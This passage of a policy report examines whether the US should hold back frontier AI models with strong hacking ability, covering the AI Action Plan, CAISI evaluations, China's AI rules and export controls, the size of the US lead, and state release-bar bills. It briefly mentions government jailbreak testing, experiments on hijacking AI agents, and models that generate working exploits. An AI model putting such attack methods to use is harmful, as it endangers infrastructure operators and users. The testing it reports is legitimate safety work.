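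The AI Action Plan does not say whether the tests should come before or after a model's release, and it attaches no consequence to a bad result. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, likened the plan's wider programme of evaluations to "FDA approvals". But the Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market, whereas CAISI could only report its findings and leave any action to the developer or another agency. The "preview" reasoning implies that defenders would have some time before rivals caught up, but the plan lets developers decide whether to use any of that time before release.

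The plan's main proposal for sharing information about threats was an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), to be run by the Department of Homeland Security. Industries such as water, finance and healthcare already have similar centres, through which members exchange warnings. Cybersecurity Dive reported that this would be the first one built around a technology, and that it would probably help agencies alert infrastructure operators to threats such as autonomous malware. The centre would have had no say over when a company released a model. It could have improved cyber readiness, but only if it had been set up and had gained its members' trust before a dangerous model arrived.

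The AI Action Plan predicted that AI would strengthen both cyber attackers and defenders, and acknowledged that many owners of critical infrastructure have little money. It said these owners could "stay ahead of emerging threats" by continuing to adopt defensive AI tools. But the three actions it recommended in that section were the new centre, guidance and better sharing of known weaknesses, none of which would pay for the tools or the staff to run them.

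In the plan, "secure by design" refers narrowly to protecting AI systems from attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. The plan's remedies are revised guidance at the Defense Department and an assurance standard for the intelligence agencies. These would make the government's own AI harder to fool, but they would not stop a well-built model from breaking into someone else's network, and they do not affect when a company sells one.

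Under the plan's incident-response measures, NIST was to help the industry include AI in its response standards and "fly-away kits", the equipment that responders carry to a victim's site. CISA was to update its playbooks for federal agencies so that security chiefs would know to consult AI officials during an emergency. A good response can limit the damage from an early release, but it gives nobody a reason or the power to postpone one.

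Although the AI Action Plan frames AI development as a race, it proposes a binding safety rule in one area, biosecurity. It calls for every institution that receives federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check customers, with enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The government can enforce this rule by withholding funding. The plan proposes nothing similar for the companies that build frontier models.

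### The argument over speed and security

Defenders of the plan argued that speed and security support each other. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan's recognition that cybersecurity, innovation and construction are complementary goals. It cited the permitting section, which pairs faster construction with a ban on foreign adversaries' technology in American AI infrastructure. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) praised the plan's work on incident response and on reliable military systems. Stanford HAI's *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan* also found that the plan kept a federal role in managing risk, through standards, evaluations and the new information-sharing centre.

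The R Street example shows that a builder can keep hostile equipment out of a data centre without losing much time. It doesn't cover a finished model that is good at hacking, where an extra month spent repairing vulnerable software delays the launch. Defenders of the plan could answer that the same model helps people find and fix flaws, so releasing it sooner protects more of them. That argument is strongest for large software firms with security teams and weakest for hospitals, because the plan lists healthcare among the critical sectors that are especially slow to adopt AI.

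Critics thought the plan's security language barely disguised an industry wish list. *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win* (Goldman, 2025) said in its headline that the agenda left ethics and safety behind. Some of the praise from business fits that reading. In endorsements collected by the American Presidency Project, Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, commended the plan's mission to win the AI race by removing roadblocks.

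The charge goes too far as a description of the plan. It continued testing for the same kinds of danger as Biden's order, along with research into how models reach their answers and how to control them. A fairer criticism is that nearly all of the security work depended on voluntary cooperation, and the plan did not replace the duty to report test results that Trump had revoked in January. A supporter might reply that the leading laboratories were already cooperating and that forcing them to would only slow them down. That was reasonable in the summer of 2025, when no company had yet withheld a model because of its hacking ability.

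Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* argued that a good policy involves the people and organisations it affects. The administration could point to the 10,000 comments it received, but the small utilities and town governments that would face AI-assisted attacks need help with repairs more than a chance to comment.

### What the government had done by early 2026

Kratsios expected agencies to carry out the policies within six to twelve months, or between January and July 2026, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. In January he told the House Science Committee that the plan's priorities were removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. The Wilson Center's account does not list security among them.

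Evaluation had moved furthest. NIST (2026) reported its progress in slides dated 27 March, which appear to show three testing agreements between CAISI and frontier laboratories. The developers waived their terms of service so that government testers could try to jailbreak the models, and both sides shared results in confidence. CAISI also led the TRAINS task force, which brought in the National Security Agency, CISA and the Energy Department to test models for cyber, chemical and biological risks. CAISI had published reports on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and its draft guidelines for running evaluations were open for comment until 31 March.

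Some of that work was older than the plan. The task force and the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI dated from 2024, and CAISI had described its early experiments on hijacking AI agents in January 2025. The plan added presidential backing.

More than six months after the plan was published, the sharing centre did not yet exist. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that Nick Andersen, the head of cybersecurity at CISA, told reporters on 3 February that it was still "a pre-decisional memo". He knew of no launch date. Officials were still weighing several options and wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already did among themselves. The centre was the plan's main means of warning the organisations least able to defend themselves.

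Other parts of the plan were at an early stage. NIST planned to start its work on security standards for AI data centres with a workshop, which it had yet to hold. It had collected about 400 responses on how to secure AI agents, and the White House's cyber director was drafting a policy framework on AI security, according to ExecutiveGov. NIST's slides did not cover incident response, but they showed only some of its work. A separate federal rule under a 2022 law, which would require infrastructure operators to report cyberattacks within 72 hours, had been delayed to May 2026.

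A Wilson Center count finished in late August 2026 found that agencies had fully delivered seven of the plan's 103 recommendations, partly delivered 54, and were working on nine more. The auditors could not verify the remaining 33 from public sources. They found no sign of the compulsory screening rules for synthetic DNA. Agencies did best, they noted, where they could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document. Agencies can provide guidance on evaluation that way, but repairing the software of thousands of hospitals and utilities takes money and staff.

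CISA was short of the staff and systems for that job. In September 2025, the DHS inspector general's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that the agency had not decided what to do with its automated system for sharing signs of attack once the law behind it expired. In February 2026, CISA was still trying to replace staff it had lost. In late May, former officials said in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) that earlier administrations would have given the agency a larger role in White House cyber policy. By then, Anthropic had been keeping Mythos from general release since April.

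## China's AI programme and the argument that a hold helps Beijing

The AI Action Plan treated delay as a loss to China, so the case against holding back releases depends on how close China is. Testers put leading Chinese models roughly four to eight months behind American ones, depending on the tests they use. Opponents of holds argue that this lead is too short to give up even a few weeks. But China also requires companies to get government clearance for a generative AI service before the Chinese public can use it, and late in 2026 it moved to control exports of its most capable models.

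### DeepSeek and the reaction in Washington

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. R1 scored close to OpenAI's o1, then one of the best American models, on tests of mathematics and coding. A week later investors sold American technology shares, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. Trump told House Republicans that evening that the release should be a "wake-up call" for American industry.

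Part of the shock was how little computing DeepSeek had needed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the company trained V3, the model R1 is built on, with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is roughly a thirtieth of the threshold that Biden's order had set as a warning sign, so a model could alarm Washington while falling far below it.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that DeepSeek showed China was not as far behind as the world had thought, and probably surprised many Chinese officials too. That made it easier in Washington to defend describing AI as a race with China. It also led the US government to test Chinese models. NIST presented CAISI's 2025 study of DeepSeek as a response to the AI Action Plan. CAISI found that DeepSeek was behind the best American models.

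R1 mattered more as a signal than as a product. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. By contrast, they say that two models from the summer of 2026, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai (Zhipu) and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic earns its money from. If the paper is right, Washington reacted in early 2025 to a commercial threat that took another year and a half to arrive.

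### AI Plus, the governance plan and open weights

China's main domestic AI policy focuses on adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the "AI Plus" policy, which tells ministries and local governments to bring AI into industry, science, consumer goods and public services. It aims for AI devices and agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. The American drafters had also stressed adoption, naming its slow pace as the bottleneck.

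Beijing presents itself abroad as the country that shares its AI. On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI plan, Premier Li Qiang promoted a Global AI Governance Action Plan and a proposed world organisation for cooperation on AI at a conference in Shanghai. The Chinese plan favours open-source sharing and help for developing countries that want to build their own AI.

Open-weight release suits both policies, although Chinese companies also have commercial reasons for it. Webster explains that publishing weights draws attention to a start-up, which helps it attract investors and staff. It also reduces the computing power the company needs to serve users, which matters because Chinese developers have too few advanced chips to answer every customer and train the next model as well. Businesses that build on Alibaba's open Qwen models may later buy its cloud services.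 Beijing benefits when foreign companies depend on Chinese technology and when cheap models undercut American prices.

Xi Jinping told the same conference in July 2026 that countries must encourage "open source and openness". Some observers took this as a promise that the releases would continue, but Webster disagrees. Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". In August 2026 Webster thought Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

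### Registration before public launch

China's 2023 rules also required any company offering a generative AI service to the public to complete a security assessment and register with the government before launch. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, traces the registration requirement to 2022, when the government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms.

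The company does the first round of testing itself. A Chinese standards committee's 2024 technical document calls for at least 2,000 test questions covering a list of risks, from subversion of the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The company submits its results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which can test the service before it goes on the public register.

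Loesel writes that officials designed China's registration scheme as a light requirement that companies could meet after launch. Regulators then turned it into a licensing system by withholding approval until they were satisfied that a model was safe and agreed with what the government calls "core socialist values". Loesel opposes government vetting in the United States and uses China as a warning, so he has a reason to emphasise the scheme's growth. He doesn't say how long approval takes or how often regulators refuse it.

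By this description, China requires preclearance for AI services offered to its public. But the rule mainly governs chatbot output in China, and would do little to stop a model with strong hacking ability from reaching foreign users as downloadable weights.

Chinese developers stayed within months of the American frontier while China required approval before launch, which counts against the claim that a country can't have such a rule and keep up in AI. But they might have moved faster without it, and releasing open-weight models gave them foreign users whatever regulators decided at home, so their record doesn't show that requiring approval has no drawbacks.

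### China's own restrictions in 2026

Webster doubted that Beijing would stop open releases for fear of dissidents using downloaded models, because officials already monitor the Chinese internet closely and the best models can need hardware worth millions of dollars. He thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests were a more plausible trigger. Other analysts also expected a change, and Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that some thought it might be imminent.

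On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), an exporter would need a licence for a large model's weights and other core technology if the model took 10^26 operations to train, had at least two trillion weights, or ranked in the global top ten on a public evaluation. The computing threshold is the same as in Biden's 2023 order. No released Chinese model had reached that threshold by 20 October, but four had passed two trillion weights.

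The draft would also ban some exports outright. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the ban would cover AI that generates malicious code and evades detection, if it meets set technical thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Tools that help find software flaws would need a licence.

Chinese officials deliberately left large gaps in the draft. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, according to an account linked to state television cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source release, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), which on 3 December still described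 the controls as a proposal. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) adds that the ministry plans automatic licences for open-source releases.

One part of the announcement took effect immediately, requiring companies to register exports of the 40 technologies in advance until the final list appears. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, and registration delayed them by days at most. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the proposal as showing that Beijing could cut off the supply, although it wasn't doing so.

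Some companies had begun to hold models back before the announcement. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai said on 14 August it would delay GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Selected security partners used the model in the meantime, and Z.ai then published the weights. In November, Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reported that Alibaba had launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive hacking ability of new models. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a DeepSeek policy of 3 December under which approval to put a model online no longer covers publishing its weights.

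These are mostly the companies' own decisions, which they can reverse. They still weaken a common view that American developers wait while every Chinese developer rushes ahead.

### The argument against holds

On 29 June 2026, the risk-analysis firm RANE warned that the administration's limits on new models threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals develop and sell competing models. Trump had made a version of this argument himself in May. OpenAI, which had just agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, said that such government access should not become the "long-term default".

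Its logic has three premises:

1. The American lead over China is short.
2. Holding an American model uses up part of that lead.
3. The United States cannot regain a lead that it has lost.

If all the premises are true, a hold gives the United States a few weeks of safety in exchange for a permanent loss, and a long hold could lose it the race. Someone could accept the premises and still favour a hold, because preventing a serious attack might be worth that loss. But the loss would be large, and it would depend mostly on the size of the lead.

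### How far behind Chinese models are

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, using an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which it could plausibly have matched the frontier. They counted a match if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of simulations that allowed for uncertainty in the scores. The gap grew to six months when they required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's.

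Epoch gives two reasons why even that estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. American companies also keep some of their strongest models unreleased, and the index covers only models with enough public scores. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models*, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a four-month gap would be nearly eight months.

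CAISI reached the same figure when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, placing it level with GPT-5, a model about eight months old. Its method gives each model an ability score and each question a difficulty score. The further a model's ability exceeds a question's difficulty, the more likely it is to answer correctly. On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 12 times the odds.

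DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind. This estimate differs from CAISI's largely because the two used different tests. CAISI fixed its list in advance and included some tests that no developer could have seen. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the result, but it checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores, and its estimate deserves more weight than a company's account of its own product.

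Hacking ability matters more here than general skill. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a model nearly seven months older, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations.

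The same institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so the lead in hacking had narrowed. It may have widened again since, because two American models of April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. The institute says its result can't predict whether open models will repeat them. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 the strongest open model.

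The evidence supports the first premise, since every independent estimate of the lag is under a year. It does not support the third as a claim about capability. The American lead had grown slightly by Epoch AI's later estimate, which put the general lag at four months, up from an average of three for January 2023 to October 2025, and one strong American release can lengthen it again.

### What 18, 30 and 90 days amount to

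The second premise is easiest to test with arithmetic. The test uses holds of 18 days (how long the June 2026 directive kept a model offline), 30 days (the voluntary window in Trump's order that month) and 90 days (a long hold). If the lag is four months, or about 120 days, an 18-day hold equals 15 per cent of it. The table repeats the calculation for longer estimates of the lag, counting 30 days to a month.

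| Estimate of the lag | 18 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Epoch AI, general ability) | 15% | 25% | 75% |
| 6 months (Epoch AI, stricter test) | 10% | 17% | 50% |
| 7 months (AISI, top of its cyber range) | 9% | 14% | 43% |
| 8 months (CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 8% | 13% | 38% |

On all of these estimates, an 18-day hold is small relative to the US lead, while a 90-day hold is large and would leave one month of the four-month lead in Epoch's main estimate.

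The calculation assumes that China lags the frontier by as much as open-weight models do. That was nearly true in the spring of 2026. Epoch scores Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus at 149.1, so China's closed models were no closer to the frontier. If more Chinese companies follow Alibaba and keep their best weights private, the open-weight lag will become a worse guide to China's lag.

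The calculation also assumes that all leading American developers stop releasing models. A hold on one company's model, such as the one the June directive imposed, leaves its American competitors' models on sale, so the country's public lead shrinks only to that of the next-best American model. A rule that held every new model for 30 days would be closer to what the calculation assumes.

If every American model came out 30 days later than it otherwise would, the public lead would shrink by 30 days in total, however many models were held. Opponents sometimes suggest that the delays add up, but they would do so only if each hold also delayed work on the next model. The two sides disagree most about whether holds would cause that further delay.

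### Whether a hold slows development

Defenders of holds reply that a developer can keep working while its model is withheld from the public. Its engineers can train the successor and use the unreleased model to help them. Epoch measures the lag between models that people can use, so a hold can shorten the measured lag without reducing the lead of the most capable American system. Chips that would have served customers might even become available for research.

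Opponents of holds answer that sales of each model fund the next one. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual revenue rate above $65 billion in August 2026, or about $178 million a day. If a hold stopped all of it, the company would lose about $3.2 billion in 18 days and $16 billion in 90. Those are upper limits, because older models would stay on sale during a hold on the newest one and some customers would buy later. Losing 18 days of revenue probably wouldn't change a company's plans, but losing 90 days, or uncertainty about when a hold would end, could make investors reluctant to pay for new data centres.

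A developer also loses feedback during a hold. Ordinary users find faults that a small group of trusted partners will miss, including ways round the safeguards. A limited preview provides some of this feedback, and Z.ai used its two-week preview to strengthen GLM-5.3's safety controls. The developer loses the most feedback on everyday uses that security specialists have no reason to try.

Another argument for holds is that they might slow Chinese companies too. Companies can improve their models by training them on the answers of better ones, a practice called distillation. Chinese companies can't easily do this with an American model that only a trusted group can use. Calculations that assume China progresses at the same pace whether or not the American model is released would then overstate what the US loses from a hold.

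A joint test by AISI and CAISI offers some support. Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on a benchmark built from 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web code. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation. American models refuse many hacking requests, so a rival trained on their answers could learn less about hacking than about other subjects. If so, safeguards on a released model already provide some of the benefit of a hold.

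GLM-5.3 suggests that Chinese progress depends less on distillation, or training on the answers of American models. Z.ai's description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model, and reports that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Its scores on tests of exploiting flaws more than doubled. Axios reported that Z.ai had trained the model on hacking tasks in controlled environments. A company that can improve its models this way needs fewer American answers to copy, so holding back American models would slow it less. Distillation may explain part of China's progress, but nobody has measured how much, and it would be risky to base a hold on the hope that rivals will stop too.

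### Foreign customers

Losing customers abroad is a stronger argument against holds than losing a few weeks' income. Replacing a model that a business has built its systems around takes time and money, so a customer that switches during a hold may not return when it ends. The claim that a lost lead can't be regained is more plausible for customers than for capability.

Chinese companies quickly saw an opportunity. *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026), an unsigned article published by The Context on 14 June, reports that Zhipu promoted its new model on "supply certainty" two days after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. Nobody can remotely switch off weights that a customer has already downloaded. Lower prices also help Chinese companies. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the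 DeepSeek model was less capable.

China's October proposal weakens the case for relying on future Chinese models. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, warned Indian businesses that they might face uncertainty about later releases and their commercial use. A foreign buyer now has to consider whether Washington might withdraw an American service and whether Beijing might withhold the next Chinese weights. Chinese suppliers keep some advantage, because the buyer can keep running the weights it already has.

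It is hard to say how much business American companies lost. Zhipu's pitch shows that the company thought foreign buyers were worried, but not that many of them switched. The risk also depends on the kind of hold. Customers can plan around a published 30-day wait before a launch because they don't yet rely on the model, whereas a sudden withdrawal breaks systems that are already running.

### Why a short lead also matters for defence

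AISI calls the lag preparation time for defenders, in which organisations with access to the best closed models can repair their software before anyone can download a model with similar abilities and no safeguards. Attackers already use the weaker models. According to Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

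A hold is useful only until attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere. Suppose an American company finishes a model that is good at hacking, and an open-weight equivalent will appear four months later whatever the company does. A 90-day hold would let trusted partners use the model for three months while attackers had neither version. Extending the hold past four months would add nothing, because attackers could download the equivalent. A longer American lead would therefore make a long hold more useful and reduce its disadvantages. A short lead is a reason to start fixing vulnerable software immediately.

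Fixing a flaw during a hold protects people only once the update reaches their machines. Until then, a published fix can show an attacker with a downloaded model where to look. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could create working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It succeeded against six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

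## Why a mandated hold looked out of reach at the end of 2025

At the end of 2025, no US law in force required a company to hold back a frontier model because it was dangerous. The race with China doesn't fully explain why. Legislators in California and New York had each passed a bill barring dangerous releases, but their Democratic governors blocked the bans or negotiated them away. In Congress, 99 senators voted to let states keep regulating AI, while a bill to make federal testing a condition of release remained in committee.

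### The Senate vote on state AI laws

In the spring of 2025 Republicans in Congress used Trump's tax and spending bill to try to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate Commerce Committee published its version of this moratorium on 5 June and tied it to $500 million in new broadband money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The moratorium mattered for release holds because a week later New York's legislature passed a bill that barred the release of unsafe models.

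The moratorium on state AI laws was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, and the White House advisers Sacks and Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to save it by negotiating a five-year version with his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, but the deal collapsed. Blackburn then joined Republican Susan Collins and Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey in moving to strike the provision, as Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) reported. The Senate struck it by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July.

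The margin of the vote to strike the moratorium exaggerates the opposition to it, since even Cruz voted to strike it once his deal had failed. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reports that the wider bill passed the Senate only on Vice President Vance's tie-breaking vote. With so few votes to spare, party leaders could not easily ignore a few Republicans who objected.

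The vote also did not show support for holding back models. Cantwell's statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* was about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, and she hoped for a federal framework that would accelerate American leadership in AI. Senators protected the states' right to legislate, which a state could use to restrict releases or for other purposes.

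### A federal bill with compulsory testing

On 29 September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would have given the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Biden had used in 2023. Every developer of such a system would have had to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused would have been barred from releasing its system, whether as a service or as open weights, and would have owed at least $1 million for each day of violation.

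Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the bill would keep a model from consumers until it met safety criteria, but the bill's text sets no standard that a model must meet. The department would report the risks it found to the developer and recommend ways to contain them, and a company could still release a model that did badly in the evaluation. Officials might have delayed a launch anyway by asking for more material, since the bill put no time limit on their requests.

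Hawley and Blumenthal designed the programme mainly to gather evidence. Within 360 days of the bill's enactment, the Energy Secretary would have had to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including any licensing requirements the test results supported. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) described a bipartisan appetite for tackling AI's biggest risks, even as the White House warned that regulation could make it harder to compete with China. But the bill went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired. In June 2026 the legislative tracker LegisLetter's *S. 2938* page still listed that referral as the bill's latest action.

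### California's bar on dangerous releases

California's legislature had gone further in August 2024, when it passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047). The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing, along with expensive modifications of them.

Before releasing such a model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer would have been barred from releasing the model until it had reduced that risk, a mandated hold with no fixed length.

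Critical harm included mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for. The damage from an attack depends partly on how many weaknesses hospitals and utilities have already fixed. The developer of a model that was good at hacking might therefore have had to wait for them to fix more, which would have made their readiness part of the legal test for release.

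An exception in the bill could have weakened this. Developers did not have to count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, unless the other source was also a covered model. Chinese developers were training their models below the 10^26 threshold for covered models, so an American company could have argued that a downloadable Chinese model already gave out the same information.

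Developers would have judged the risk themselves and could have released a model without approval from California officials. They would have had up to 30 days after release to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance. The attorney general could then have sued and asked a judge for an injunction. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, or $10 million if that computing cost $100 million, and 30 per cent for later violations.

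According to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), SB 1047 passed the state Assembly by 49 votes to 15. Elon Musk supported it, while Nancy Pelosi, the San Francisco congresswoman, criticised its potential harm to innovation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), which doesn't mention China, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do, though he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

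### The disclosure laws of 2025

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), the law mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new frontier model available, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and report serious incidents. The law does not bar any release, and a company can post its report and launch its model on the same day.

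SB 53 also uses the 10^26 threshold, but its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. So in 2025 Newsom accepted the kind of size-based rule he had criticised in 2024. The two positions may be consistent, because a duty to publish does less damage than a ban if it falls on the wrong companies. But his change suggests that he objected to SB 1047 mostly because of what it demanded of developers. Legislators weakened even SB 53 before it reached him, cutting its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

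New York's legislature chose to bar large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could seek an injunction and fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation.

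Both houses passed the bill on 12 June, and Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed a rewrite that copied SB 53 almost word for word. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, won back a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office to oversee AI. They gave up the ban on releasing unsafe models. Hochul said she wanted the changes because the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025). That complaint is fair for a phrase like "unreasonable risk", which neither the bill nor any court had defined for AI.

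Hochul signed the legislature's original text on 19 December and left the changes she had agreed with lawmakers, including repeal of the release bar, for a second bill. New York therefore ended 2025 with the bar in its enacted law. Alston & Bird, a law firm, gave the Act's effective date as 19 March 2026. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). If both dates are right, New York had a mandated hold in force for eight days.

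The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps two weaker conditions. From January 2027, a large developer must file a statement of its names, addresses, owners and contacts before it deploys a model in the state. It must also follow its own published safety framework or face a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A company that promised to withhold any model above a set level of danger could therefore be fined for releasing one. But it could rewrite the promise, as long as it published the new version with a justification within 30 days.

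| Measure | Position at the end of 2025 | Bar on release | Hacking that counts as a severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Yes, if an unreasonable risk remains | Attacks on critical infrastructure that the model carries out or gives precise instructions for |
| SB 53 | Signed, in force from 1 January 2026 | No | Cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight |
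| RAISE Act as signed | Enacted, not yet in force | Yes, if release creates an unreasonable risk | Crimes by a model without meaningful human intervention |
| RAISE Act as amended | Agreed, not yet enacted | No | Same as SB 53 |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | In committee | Only if the developer refuses to take part in testing | Threats to critical infrastructure, for study only |

The last column shows a gap in the New York bar. A criminal who directs a model step by step through a break-in is a human intervening in its conduct, so the resulting damage might not have counted as a critical harm. Even if Hochul had signed the RAISE Act unchanged, a company with a strong hacking model could have argued that the bar applied only to attacks the model might carry out by itself. SB 1047 would have covered those attacks and the ones directed by a person.

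### Trump's order against state laws

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. He opened the order by linking AI leadership to American security and "dominance across many domains". He also called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

Taft's *Executive Order 14365* explains that the order doesn't overturn any state AI law. Trump told federal agencies to challenge certain state laws in court, attach conditions to federal funding, and propose legislation that would override the states. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* identifies the funding at stake as broadband money, so Trump was applying much the same pressure that the moratorium's sponsors had tried in June.

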